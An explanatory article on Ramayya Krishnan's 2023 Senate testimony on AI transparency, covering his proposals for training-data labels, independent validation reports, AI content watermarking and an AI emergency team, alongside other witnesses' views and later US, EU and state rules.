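# Ramayya Krishnan's 2023 Senate testimony on AI transparency

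## Who is Ramayya Krishnan, and what was the hearing about?

Ramayya Krishnan is a professor of management science and information systems at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. On 12 September 2023, while he was dean of the university's Heinz College of Information Systems and Public Policy, he testified to a United States Senate subcommittee about transparency in artificial intelligence (AI), meaning what the companies that build AI systems should have to reveal about them and to whom. He made four proposals to Congress, including a standard label for training data and a national emergency team for AI failures.

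Krishnan submitted a written statement, gave spoken testimony at the hearing, and later sent written answers to questions from six senators. All three appear in the hearing's printed record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They do not always match, so it matters which one a proposal comes from.

### Krishnan's career

Krishnan studied mechanical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras and took his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin. He has taught at Carnegie Mellon since 1988, according to his official university biography, *Ramayya Krishnan*. His field, management science, uses mathematical models and data to help organisations make decisions, such as how much stock to hold or where to station ambulances. His best-known work is on electronic commerce and managing information risk. NITRD's *Ramayya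 Krishnan*, a profile from the federal programme that coordinates computing research, also lists a long-standing interest in how consumers behave in digital settings. He has also been president of INFORMS, an international society for operations research and analytics.

Krishnan came to AI policy from the study of organisations and decisions, and his proposals reflect that background. He borrowed most of them from institutions that already work in other fields: audited accounts, nutrition labels, product-testing laboratories and computer emergency teams.

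Krishnan ran Heinz College from 2008, at first as interim dean, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kirsten Martin Appointed the H. John Heinz III Dean*. From 2019 he was also founding faculty director of the Block Center for Technology and Society, which studies the responsible use of AI and the future of work. The software executive Keith Block and his wife, Suzanne Kelley, paid to establish the center.

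Both appointments ended in 2025. Carnegie Mellon University announced in June that Kirsten Martin, a scholar of technology ethics, would become dean on 1 July and that Krishnan would return to the faculty. He gave up the leadership of the Block Center the same month, and the university then listed him as William W. and Ruth F. Cooper Professor of Management Science and Information Systems. He also directs the AI Measurement Science and Engineering Cooperative Research Center (AIMSEC), which the university runs with federal money.

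In 2023 Krishnan was a member of the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a federal committee of outside experts that Congress created. He told the senators, both in writing and aloud, that he was not speaking for the committee, so the four recommendations are his own.

### The hearing

The Senate Commerce Committee's subcommittee on consumer protection, product safety and data security held the hearing, which lasted about two hours. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, chaired it, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the ranking member (the senior Republican). In his opening statement, *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hickenlooper (2023) set three aims: to help Americans understand what AI can and cannot do, to reduce its risks to consumers, and to raise public trust in AI systems through transparency.

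The third aim shaped the afternoon's discussion. Hickenlooper treated transparency as a way to earn trust, which several witnesses treated as a way to get people to use AI. Krishnan similarly argued for more accountability, partly because he expected it to speed up responsible adoption.

ChatGPT had been released nine months earlier. In July, seven leading AI companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to develop ways of telling people when sound or images came from AI. Congress had passed neither a comprehensive privacy law nor a general law on AI, and Jerry Moran, a Republican from Kansas, found it "annoying" to be taking up AI before finishing a privacy law. Blackburn called the week "AI Week on the Hill". The Judiciary Committee was holding its own AI hearing that afternoon, and the next day senators were due to attend the first AI Insight Forum, a series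 of closed meetings with technology executives, researchers and advocates. European Union legislators expected to finish the AI Act by the end of the year.

Some senators on the committee were wary of new rules. Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the full committee, submitted a statement urging Congress to pause before regulating. He argued that Congress understood so little about AI that regulating it would do more harm than good. Todd Young of Indiana thought existing law would cover the vast majority of concerns and wanted Congress to fill only the gaps.

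Three other witnesses sat beside Krishnan, each representing an organisation:

- Victoria Espinel was chief executive of BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade association for companies that sell software to other businesses; Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Adobe were among its members. She asked for a national law. It would require companies to run risk-management programmes, to assess the impact of high-risk uses every year and to certify publicly that they had done so. She too was a member of NAIAC and, like Krishnan, did not speak for it.
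- Sam Gregory directed WITNESS, which, as Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Dean Testifies Before Senate Subcommittee on the Need for Transparency* explains, helps people use video and technology to defend human rights. He spoke mainly about deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, video and voices. He wanted Congress to start from people's rights as well as from a ranking of risks.
- Rob Strayer led policy at the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members come from across the technology sector. He held that Congress should first check which harms existing law already covers, and that no transparency rule should force a company to hand over source code or sensitive intellectual property.

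The two trade associations gave Congress different advice on timing. Espinel told Congress "Do not wait," while Strayer wanted legislators to review existing statutes and the progress of international standards before writing anything new. Krishnan, the only academic of the four witnesses, was closer to Espinel on timing but asked for more disclosure than either association did.

### The AI pipeline and what companies kept back

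Krishnan organised his argument around what he called the AI pipeline, the chain that runs from training data to a model to an application. In the case of software that ranks job applicants, a developer first gathers a large amount of text, much of it from the internet, and trains a model on it by adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts text well. The developer then tunes the model on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. A second company builds the model into a ranking program, which an employer buys. The applicant ranked last has dealt only with the employer, but the low score may have been caused by the data the developer used.

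Espinel divided the same chain into developers, who make an AI system, and deployers, who use it. She argued that the law should give them separate duties because they know different things. A developer knows what data went into training, while a bank that uses the system knows who got a loan. Krishnan's complaint was about developers. In his written statement, *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Krishnan (2023) objected that leading vendors would not disclose the nature and origin of the data they had used to train and tune their models. Nor would they disclose how they had carried out the training and the "alignment", the part of the process that steers a model away from toxic or harmful responses.

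He called the matter urgent because companies were considering these models for high-stakes applications, where failure can seriously harm a person or society. When Young asked for examples, he named autonomous vehicles, health care, hiring and housing, and said the concern applies wherever AI allocates important and scarce resources. His written statement also lists criminal justice.

Krishnan linked the secrecy to threats to privacy and security, the use of copyrighted work without payment, and harm to individuals and communities from biased or unreliable systems. An illustrator who cannot find out whether a developer copied her pictures has no way to ask for a fee, so secrecy itself causes much of that harm. But a biased hiring model would be just as biased if its developer published everything. Disclosure helps in that case only if someone competent reads the published material and has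 the power to act on it, which may be why Krishnan paired disclosure with outside checking.

His claim about the vendors was general. His written statement doesn't name any companies or tally what each one disclosed, though at one point he limits the claim to vendors of "closed source" models, whose inner workings the developer keeps private.

### NIST and its risk framework

Three of the four recommendations give a role to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so its powers matter to all three. NIST is an agency of the US Commerce Department that Congress founded in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. It works on measurement, including reference materials, test methods and technical standards. It does not regulate industries or enforce mandatory standards, as explained in *NIST*, an overview from IEEE, the engineers' professional association. A 1995 law directs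 it to coordinate federal and private-sector work on technical standards, but it does not control what other agencies do about standards, according to *U.S. Standards System*.

A NIST document is therefore voluntary unless someone with authority requires its use. Espinel noted in her written statement, for example, that NIST's guide to cybersecurity risk is voluntary for companies, but federal agencies have had to use it since 2017.

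The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which NIST released in January 2023, is a guide of the same type. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, a set of slides from that year, presents it as a voluntary resource for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. The framework sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the employer with the hiring software, governing might mean deciding who is responsible for the software and what rules its users must follow. Mapping might mean working out where the company uses it, whom it could hurt and how, for instance by marking down older applicants. Measuring might mean testing whether and how often this happens, and managing might mean acting on the result by fixing, restricting or dropping the software.

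NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) states that the actions under these headings are not a checklist and need not be done in order. This leaves much to the user, so two employers could both follow the framework in good faith and still tolerate quite different error rates.

Krishnan proposed using profiles, which are versions of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* that each fit one sector or use. In his written answers, he told Hickenlooper that profiles provide a way to set acceptable risk thresholds for particular uses. At the hearing, he told Blackburn that profiles, together with proper standard-setting for high-risk applications, could produce standards for both data and model testing that other countries might adopt. The framework defines a profile more loosely, as an application of the framework to a specific setting based on the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources. Under that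 definition, each employer would choose its own risk tolerance for hiring, so an outside body would have to set the threshold for it to be the same at every company. NIST has no power to impose one, so Krishnan's idea needs the backing of Congress or a sector regulator. NIST is now revising version 1.0 of the framework.

### The four recommendations

In the order of his spoken testimony, Krishnan asked Congress to do the following:

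1. Require every federal agency to use the AI RMF when it designs, develops, buys, uses or manages AI.
2. Require standardised documentation of training data that an outside auditor can verify, and an independent validation report on any AI system in a high-stakes application.
3. Require all AI models that produce content to label it as AI-made, and require a tool that can detect the label.
4. Set up a body to record AI failures and weaknesses, test models and spread solutions, on the pattern of the computer emergency response team that the government established after an early internet attack in 1988.

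In the written statement, Krishnan also promises four recommendations but numbers them differently, under only two main headings. The first covers federal use of the AI RMF. The second, on transparency, has three parts: (a) content labels, (b) the AI pipeline, including both data documentation and validation reports, and (c) the emergency team. Someone who reads only the written version could easily count two proposals, or five. The spoken order is clearer. It also lists the emergency team separately, which makes sense because responding to failures is a different job from disclosing information.

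Krishnan added that success would depend in part on teaching AI skills from primary school to community college, and on helping workers whose jobs AI changes. He mentioned wage insurance, which typically replaces part of the lost income when someone loses a job and has to take one that pays less.

The first recommendation met little opposition at the hearing. Moran was already working on an amendment to the annual defence bill that would have required federal agencies to apply the framework. Espinel supported its use by the government, including in purchasing, and Strayer's association had encouraged the administration to consider writing it into federal contracts. The proposal could reach private companies through purchasing, because a vendor that wanted government business would have to satisfy an agency following the framework. It would not affect companies that sold only to hospitals,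 landlords or private employers. Espinel praised the framework but told Hickenlooper that it was not sufficient, and that the law should require companies to assess and manage the risks of high-risk AI.

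## What should AI developers disclose, and who should check it?

Krishnan's second recommendation, for data documentation and validation reports, was also meant to cover AI that private companies sell to one another. His written statement lists both requirements under a heading about high-stakes applications, but his spoken testimony does not limit the data documentation to those applications. The spoken version is easier to apply because the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know in advance whether a customer will use it to write birthday poems or to rank job applicants.

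### Documenting the training data

The written statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's printed record lists what the documentation should contain, starting with the source of the data, including whether that source was public or private, and the developer's rights to use the data. Both the source and the rights are needed because a newspaper article that anyone can read online may still be under copyright.

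Krishnan also wanted the people and companies that own data to be able to opt out of its use in AI training. He wanted developers to respect robots.txt, a text file in which a website's owner tells crawlers (programs that copy web pages) which pages to leave alone. The file works only if developers obey it, and it does not affect copies they have already made. Krishnan therefore wanted owners to be able to withdraw data that developers had already collected from use in training or tuning. He did not say what should happen to a model already trained on that data. Deleting the data does not remove its influence on the model, and the surest remedy, retraining the model without it, can be very expensive.

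An opt-out is more a rule of conduct than a disclosure, and it is unclear how far he wanted the law to require it. After his list, he asked Congress only for standardised documentation that an outsider can verify. He favoured a stricter rule for chatbots, telling Hickenlooper at the hearing that people should have to opt in before a company could train on their conversations, a default he took from earlier work on privacy. He also described a technical defence for artists, developed at the University of Chicago, which makes changes to a picture that the human eye cannot see but that make it useless for training. A developer who wanted the picture would then have to license it.

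The last entry is a bias analysis, in which the developer would name the standards it used and show how it looked for structural bias, such as medical records that come mostly from one group of patients. In his spoken testimony, Krishnan more tentatively added a check for adversarial attacks on the data, in which someone plants corrupted examples to make the model malfunction later.

Krishnan compared the result to a nutrition label and to audited financial statements. A nutrition label gives the same facts in the same format on every packet, so shoppers can compare products. Audited financial statements have been checked by an outsider against the company's records. A standard label for AI would give auditors a fixed set of claims to check, and the audit would mean that buyers didn't have to simply trust the developer.

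Many developers already publish model cards or system cards, which are short documents describing a model or a whole AI product. Strayer told Blackburn that these cards cover a model's limits, its intended uses and where its datasets came from, and called them "pretty fulsome explanations". Krishnan disagreed in a later written answer to Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat. He wrote that the cards made only high-level statements about data and that there was no standard template with the required detail. He suggested tracking developers' progress using the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard that researchers had just published for the first time.

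### The model validation report

The validation report would follow several earlier steps. NIST would first write standards for a high-stakes field, so that users knew a system's intended uses and how reliable to expect it to be. Someone (Krishnan does not say who) would then specify the test data, the measurements and a sandbox, a closed environment in which a system can fail without hurting anyone. The requirements would depend on how risky the use was. An auditor would run the tests and give assurance before deployment, and monitoring would continue afterwards to a set standard. Krishnan's model was Underwriters Laboratories, the American company that tests electrical goods and other products for safety.

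Krishnan left open which fields would count. In his submitted text, *Testimony Before the Subcommittee on Consumer Protection, Product Safety and Data Security*, Krishnan (2023) asked NIST for standards in "these important societal domains". Health care, recruiting and criminal justice appear at the same point in the printed record, but only as examples. Whoever drew up the final list would decide how many products needed a report.

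Krishnan thought "red teaming", the practice of attacking a system to find its faults, had come to mean little more than "prompt hacking", or typing in requests that make a chatbot misbehave. In his written answer to Hickenlooper, he called this too narrow. He wanted tests before deployment to cover reliability errors, misuse and deliberate attacks such as corrupting data, and to examine the effects of the whole system, including the people who work with it.

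Separate test data matters because a model may already have seen the test questions during training. A developer's published results can then mislead, just as a student who has memorised last year's exam can score well without understanding the subject. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. It also found that companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat an evaluation, and that only some let third parties assess a model before release.

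### What a label would miss

An invented example shows why Krishnan wanted both documents. A small company sells a program that reads résumés and picks candidates to interview. The company trained it on 400,000 old job applications and the resulting hiring decisions.

An employer would learn from the label that the applications came from twelve firms, that the company had a licence to use them and that applicants could withdraw theirs. The employer would also learn from the bias analysis that only 6% of the applicants were over 55. This low share is a warning, but it isn't enough to determine how the program treats older people, because a program can treat a small group fairly, or treat a large one badly if it learned from managers who did so.

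To find out, the auditor takes 1,000 new résumés and makes two copies of each, identical except that one gives 1990 as the graduation year and the other gives 2015. The program picks 300 (30%) of the 2015 copies and 210 (21%) of the 1990 copies, so older-looking applicants get interviews 0.7 times as often as younger-looking ones with the same record. If the standard for hiring software required a ratio of at least 0.9, the program would fail.

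That test would not show whether the company had copied the 400,000 applications from a job site without permission. To find out, the auditor would have to check the label against the company's contracts.

Espinel's written statement describes an algorithm that hospitals used to identify patients in need of urgent care. Researchers found that it gave Black patients lower risk scores than white patients who were similarly sick. The algorithm used past health spending as a stand-in for future medical need, and Black patients had historically had less access to care. A label that listed "hospital cost records" would have been accurate, but few readers would have spotted the problem.

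### From federal agencies to other sectors

In Krishnan's plan, an AI RMF profile for hiring could set the required ratio for hiring software. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission might enforce it. In a written answer to Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, Krishnan named that agency as an example of those with existing authority that should govern AI in their own fields. Those agencies would need more money and expertise. He also wanted a new commission to coordinate AI standards with other governments.

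Krishnan proposed that federal agencies adopt the AI RMF first. He argued that many groups had contributed to it, and that making it the standard in government would encourage responsible use elsewhere. He did not explain in detail how it would do so. Purchasing is one route, and imitation could be another, if an agency worked out how to measure errors in benefit decisions and a bank then borrowed the method. He also asked for investment in workshops like one that NIST and Carnegie Mellon had held, where academics and people from banking, health care and consulting discussed the remaining obstacles to using AI responsibly.

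Moran's amendment to the defence bill was narrower. As he described it at the hearing, it would require agencies to apply the framework when using AI systems, whereas Krishnan's list also included design, development and procurement. Moran and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the idea as a separate bill in November 2023, but Congress did not pass it.

The main federal rules have come from the White House instead. Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and provide human oversight. It does not make the AI RMF compulsory. Agencies must therefore do much of what Krishnan wanted, but the requirements have a weaker legal basis than he proposed. The memorandum replaced one that the Biden administration had issued only a year earlier, and a statute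 would have been harder to replace.

### Secrecy, judgement and existing law

In his written statement, Strayer warned that disclosing source code could expose trade secrets and help malicious actors manipulate a system. He also thought detailed rules would burden low-risk products without helping their users. Krishnan's proposal avoids much of this because he did not ask for source code and limited the validation report to high-stakes uses. His comparison with financial accounts also allows for some secrecy, since a financial auditor sees ledgers that shareholders never see. An AI auditor could likewise inspect the full list of datasets and publish only a summary and a verdict.

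A confidential audit would probably satisfy an employer who wants to know whether a vendor had the right to use its data. It would help a photographer much less if she wants to know whether her pictures are in the collection, because a summary would not list them. She needs either a detailed public record, which really would conflict with trade secrecy, or an auditor who will answer questions about individual works. Krishnan did not propose such an auditor, but his scheme could include one.

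Espinel wanted companies' own staff to carry out annual impact assessments. In a written answer to Cruz, she said that internal teams could consider information that would be hard to share with third parties without raising trade-secret and privacy concerns. Internal assessment protects secrets better than Krishnan's audit does, but the public has to trust the company's own certification.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, attacked the comparison with accounting in a letter to the subcommittee. He wrote that the numbers in a ledger "either add up or don't", whereas no metric gives the correct amount of privacy or safety. He is right about part of the proposal. An auditor can establish whether a developer holds a licence, or that the ratio in the hiring example is 0.7, but not that 0.7 is too low. Someone has to choose the threshold, so the quality of the validation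 report is limited by the quality of the standard it uses.

Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another think tank, supported the AI RMF in a statement for the record but said it was no "silver bullet", because fairness has no fixed formula. One shopping site might recommend products purely by taste, while another also considers the customer's budget. Both could work without error and still give rich and poor customers different suggestions. Omaar wanted companies to choose their own controls and regulators to penalise them according to the harm they caused and the care they had taken. That would be cheaper at the start, but it depends on someone noticing the harm, which is hard for the older applicant in the hiring example, who sees only a rejection.

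Cruz's case for pausing has the same weakness. He argued that laws such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964 already apply to AI and that the government should enforce them before Congress adds more. Krishnan agreed that existing law could govern particular uses. But a ban on discrimination is hard to enforce without evidence, and a validation report would provide some of that evidence.

Cruz had a stronger argument about the burden of mandatory impact assessments. In a written question to Espinel, he compared them to federal environmental reviews, which he said averaged more than 600 pages and 4.5 years. She answered that a law could limit an assessment to a core set of information. Thierer added that developers update some systems weekly or daily, so an audit could be out of date before it was finished. The continuous monitoring Krishnan proposed would help with that, but he did not say how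 large a change would require a new report.

His written statement, spoken testimony and written answers also set no penalty for a false label or a missing report, and they give no estimate of what labels and reports would cost. He did not say who would accredit the auditors, or whether developers would pay them the way companies pay their accountants. It is also unclear how much of each disclosure document the public could read. This last gap is the most serious because it determines whether the proposal informs the people affected by AI or only the companies that buy it.

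### What developers disclose in 2026

The index that Krishnan recommended to Luján scores major developers on 100 indicators of transparency. Wan and colleagues report that the average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40.69 in the latest edition, from December 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average fell partly because scoring became stricter. Stanford University (2025) noted that this was the first edition to change the original criteria, and the researchers made several indicators stricter, according to the project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

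Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The index covers several items on Krishnan's list, including the largest public and licensed sources and how to opt out of crawling. But none of its 34 indicators on how a model is made covers analysis of bias in the data, so a company could get a perfect score without disclosing everything on his label. IBM's result weakens the claim that secrecy is commercially necessary, but it is limited evidence because IBM sells mainly to businesses, and such companies generally scored higher.

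Krishnan complained about closed models in his written statement, but developers of open ones can disclose just as little about their data. "Open" here usually means that anyone can download the trained model. Three influential developers of such models, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30 on the index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the open-source definition calls for. Fuller disclosure is possible. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model with the data and training code.

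Congress has not required any of this. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, said at the hearing that she was working on a bill with John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, to make companies identify and reduce AI risks. They introduced it in November 2023 as S. 3312. Companies using AI for important decisions, such as those about jobs or housing, would have had to file transparency reports with the Commerce Department. For the most critical systems, companies would have certified their own compliance with testing standards, whereas Krishnan wanted an outsider to check. The committee approved the bill in July 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

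The European Union has gone further on data disclosure. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers releasing new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official template and have a policy for respecting copyright owners' opt-outs. This covers much of what Krishnan said about sources and opt-outs. But the summary does not list individual works, and no independent auditor has to verify it.

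California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites, including the sources or owners, whether the data include copyrighted material and whether the developer bought or licensed them. Such a summary is close to what Krishnan had found inadequate in model cards. The law does not require an outside audit or a bias analysis.

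Illinois has adopted the independent check for large frontier developers. SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits begin in 2028. They apply to the companies that build the most advanced models, whereas Krishnan wanted a report on each system in a high-stakes application. A small vendor of résumé software would therefore not need an audit.

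## How should AI-generated content be labelled?

In the written statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Krishnan's third recommendation was that Congress require every AI model that produces content to label its output, whether the developer keeps the model private or lets anyone download it. The developer would also have to supply a tool that detects the label. He noted that no standard label or detection tool existed in 2023.

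Krishnan gave two reasons for labelling AI-generated content. The first was that people need to know what they are looking at. He mentioned students handing in AI-written essays, fake recordings of well-known artists, and threats to human rights and democracy. The second was that developers need to know what they are training on, because they copy material from the internet in bulk and a growing share of it comes from other models. Krishnan warned that this affects model performance, since a model that learns mostly from model output tends to lose the rarer patterns in human work. With a reliable label, developers could exclude such material, or at least know how much of it there was.

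In a written answer to Klobuchar, Krishnan explained that he meant the labels he proposed only to inform people how a picture was made, not to judge what it showed. Gregory agreed, and pointed out that most people who make synthetic media do so without malice.

### Watermarks and signed records

The written statement asks for "watermarking and provenance technology". Provenance is information about how content was made and altered. Gregory complained that people use "watermarking" for several things, including a visible "Made with AI" caption, which anyone can crop out.

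An invisible watermark is a signal in the picture itself. In a simplified version, the generator divides the picture into 10,000 small patches and makes each one lighter or darker than its neighbours, by too little for the eye to notice. A secret key determines which patches are lighter and which are darker. The detector has the same key and counts the patches that match it. In an unmarked photograph, about 5,000 match by chance, and the count is rarely more than 150 above or below that. In a marked picture, the count might be 6,000. If compression reduces it to 5,200, the detector can still report a watermark with some confidence, because only about one unmarked photograph in 30,000 would have a count that high by chance.

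The detector's operator must choose the count at which it reports a watermark. A lower threshold catches more degraded watermarks but also wrongly flags more photographs that have none. SynthID, which Google released for images two weeks before the hearing, uses trained neural networks instead of a fixed grid of patches, but it also hides a signal that matching software can find.

Text leaves much less room for a watermark. A language model chooses each word from several plausible ones, and a watermark can make it favour words on a secret list. A one-line answer contains very few of these choices, compared with hundreds in a long essay, and rewording the essay undoes many of them. Krishnan's written statement describes text as a remaining challenge.

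The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry-led group, publishes a standard that works differently. It attaches a record to the file:

1. The generator writes down what it did, for example that an AI model made the picture on a certain date.
2. It computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the picture, and adds the hash to the record.
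3. It signs the record with a cryptographic key that only its owner holds.
4. If someone later crops the picture in an editing program that supports the standard, the program adds a signed entry of its own.
5. The viewer's software checks the signatures and computes the hash again. A mismatch means that someone has changed the picture or the record since the last signature.

A signed record can hold a picture's whole history, while a watermark usually carries little information. Anyone with the right software can check the record, but detecting a watermark requires the key. However, the record is attached to the file rather than stored in the pixels, so a screenshot doesn't preserve it. Gregory expected any effective system to combine signed records with watermarks or visible labels. A watermark can also carry an identification number that software can use to look up a missing record.

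### From the generator to the viewer

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a picture of a collapsed bridge in their town. A commercial service could add a watermark and a C2PA record before it delivers the picture, but someone who runs an open model on their own computer can switch the labelling off. Hickenlooper mentioned a user who had removed image watermarks by changing one line of open-source code.

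A neighbour then takes a screenshot of the picture, which loses the record but probably keeps the watermark. Someone determined to deceive can also scramble the watermark's hidden pattern by running the picture through a second model that redraws it almost exactly. In a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, the winning team removed about 95% of the watermarks with little visible damage to the images.

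A social media platform then compresses the picture and may discard the attached record. If the record arrives intact, the platform still has to choose to show it. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with a C2PA record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and they had to open the description to see this. The platforms were therefore a greater weakness for C2PA than its cryptography, and Krishnan's proposal did not require them to do anything.

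Forgery can also make real content look fake. Someone who copies an AI watermark onto a genuine photograph of a collapsed bridge could persuade people that the bridge is still standing. Forging a C2PA signature is much harder without the key, but someone can use a C2PA camera to photograph a fake on a screen. The record would correctly show that a camera took the picture, but viewers might wrongly conclude that the scene was real. For this reason, Gregory insisted that provenance does not prove truth. He feared that the public would trust a state propaganda channel because it used the technology and doubt a citizen journalist who could not use it.

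A viewer who sees no label on a picture cannot tell whether the picture is real or has lost its label. In her statement for the record, Omaar wanted Congress to direct NIST to support provenance methods for both human-made and AI-made content, instead of simply requiring systems to disclose AI output. That would help with missing labels, because a newspaper could then sign its own photographs. Krishnan's written answers lean toward this approach, since they mention the lack of a common standard for cameras as well as for models.

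Some frauds give victims no chance to check whether a voice is real. Maria Cantwell of Washington, who chaired the full committee, described a family in her state who got a phone call in their daughter's voice. A man seemed to be threatening to hurt her unless they sent $10,000. Even a perfect watermark in the cloned voice would have helped only if the family's phone could detect it during the call.

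### Guessing without a label

Reading a label is different from guessing whether an unlabelled picture is synthetic. For the latter, a developer trains software on many real and synthetic examples until it recognises statistical traces that generators leave behind. The software then estimates the probability that a picture is synthetic. It has no key to check against, and a new generator may leave traces that were not in the training examples.

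In a written question, Cruz quoted Krishnan's demand for labels and detection tools and asked how often the best existing tools wrongly identified authentic images as AI-generated. Krishnan restated the proposal, added that the technology for detecting unlabelled AI content was constantly improving, and cited four papers. He did not give a false-positive rate for tools that read labels or for tools that assess unlabelled content.

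The false-positive rate matters because most pictures are real. Suppose a platform checks a million images, 10,000 of them synthetic, with a tool that catches 90% of the synthetic images and wrongly flags 2% of the authentic ones. The tool would flag 9,000 synthetic images and 19,800 authentic ones, so more than two-thirds of the flagged images would be authentic. A label reader with the one-in-30,000 error rate from the earlier example would wrongly flag about 33 authentic images.

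Cruz had good reason to ask. In July 2023, two months before the hearing, OpenAI withdrew its tool for detecting AI-written text. In the company's tests, the tool had caught 26% of AI-written passages and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. Fake images and video have also proved hard to detect. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, which tested open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online, found that their scores were 45% lower for images and 50% lower for video than on earlier laboratory benchmarks.

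Krishnan conceded in a written reply to Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, that without a labelling standard, tools would both miss synthetic content and flag real content. Platforms would therefore probably combine the tools with user complaints and oversight boards, he wrote. He expected identifying synthetic content to be straightforward once a standard existed, but that is true only of content that still has its label.

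### How broad was the demand?

Krishnan's position shifts in the printed record. His written statement and opening speech both cover all content, including text. When Cantwell asked about deepfakes, he said that the requirement was "for images and video" and that text was "a huge issue" that needed research. Later in the hearing, Luján asked whether Congress should require companies to label *any* AI-generated content, and he said yes.

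The narrower version is easier to defend, since nobody could reliably comply with a labelling requirement for text at the time. But excluding text gives up much of what Krishnan wanted, because the cheating student in his written statement submits an essay, and much of the material developers collect to train language models is text. The narrower version also excludes audio, probably by accident, as he told Klobuchar in a written answer that audio watermarks could reduce voice-cloning fraud.

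In his written answers, Krishnan also proposed an enforceable code of conduct for synthetic media. He wanted Congress to give a lead agency the money and power to enforce it, such as the Federal Election Commission for elections or consumer-protection agencies for fraud. He did not draft the code, but it could address the use of correctly labelled fakes to harass people, which labels can't.

Krishnan also softened the demand for a law in his answers to Schatz and Luján. He admitted that some open models would always fail to comply, but said it would be "a major step forward" if all the major developers *voluntarily* adopted the requirements. He may have meant this as second best, since both answers begin by endorsing a requirement. Either way, he accepted that the label would mainly cover people who use mainstream tools and do not try to hide it. That is still a great many, because most people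 who share a misleading picture did not make it.

Gregory thought the law might reach open models by requiring developers to build the watermark into the training data or the underlying model, where it is harder to switch off. But he also thought a strict rule could strengthen the few large companies that can build reliable watermarks, because small companies and volunteer projects may be unable to.

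### Privacy, access and education

Labels can also hurt the people who make content. Gregory wanted them to show how AI was used without revealing who used it. A survivor of domestic violence may need to publish a video anonymously, and an authoritarian government could use a file's provenance record to identify the dissident who made it. He asked Congress to keep personal data out of provenance records by default, to let people redact those records, and to make provenance tools optional for anything made without AI. Krishnan's statement does not discuss this risk. He told Schatz that auditors would find it useful to see which model or device had made a picture and how the picture had changed since, but identifying the device can reveal its owner.

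Gregory also warned that the journalists, election officials and human rights workers who most need detection tools often can't get them or lack the expertise to interpret the results. The tools also tend to work worse in less widely spoken languages. In March 2023 his organisation, WITNESS, began a pilot that connects local journalists and fact-checkers with forensic experts, and it has handled cases in Spanish, Arabic and Russian. The people who consult it often need to prove that footage is real, because politicians have learned to dismiss embarrassing recordings as deepfakes. In WITNESS's experience, public use of unreliable detectors has made this worse by casting doubt on genuine footage.

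Gregory acknowledged that handing out better tools has a drawback, because a forger can test a fake against a fully open detector until it passes. Krishnan hoped his proposed emergency team could trace unlabelled deepfakes, which would keep some of the expertise in one place.

Krishnan told Cantwell that labels would not be enough without education, because people need to know how to use the information. His centre at Carnegie Mellon had produced a guide to generative AI for voters. People will misread a harmless holiday card if they think "AI-generated" means "false", and they will be deceived by an unlabelled fake such as the bridge if they assume that anything without a label is true.

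### Altering pictures to resist training

The University of Chicago tool that Krishnan recommended to artists also hides changes in a picture, but it is meant to keep models from copying the artist's style. He did not name the tool, though his description fits Glaze, which the university's researchers released in 2023. A person looking at a charcoal portrait altered by Glaze still sees a charcoal portrait, but a model trained on it may learn a style closer to an abstract oil painting, and so fail to imitate the artist when a user asks it to.

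Krishnan hoped that such tools would push developers towards licensing, but this depends on the alteration being hard to undo. Robert Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze and similar tools in 2024 and found that simple methods, such as enlarging the image with ordinary software, defeated them. The tools also cannot help with pictures that developers have already copied. Gregory mentioned an alternative in which the artist uses a C2PA record to state whether developers may train on the work. This is easier to use but relies on developers to respect the artist's choice.

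### Labelling rules in 2026

Congress has not passed a general labelling law. Schatz and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the AI Labeling Act in July 2023. It would have required visible labels on AI-made images, video, audio and text, along with identifying information in the file, but it lapsed without a vote in January 2025. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content*, published in November 2024, surveys watermarking, provenance and detection methods, but its guidance is not binding.

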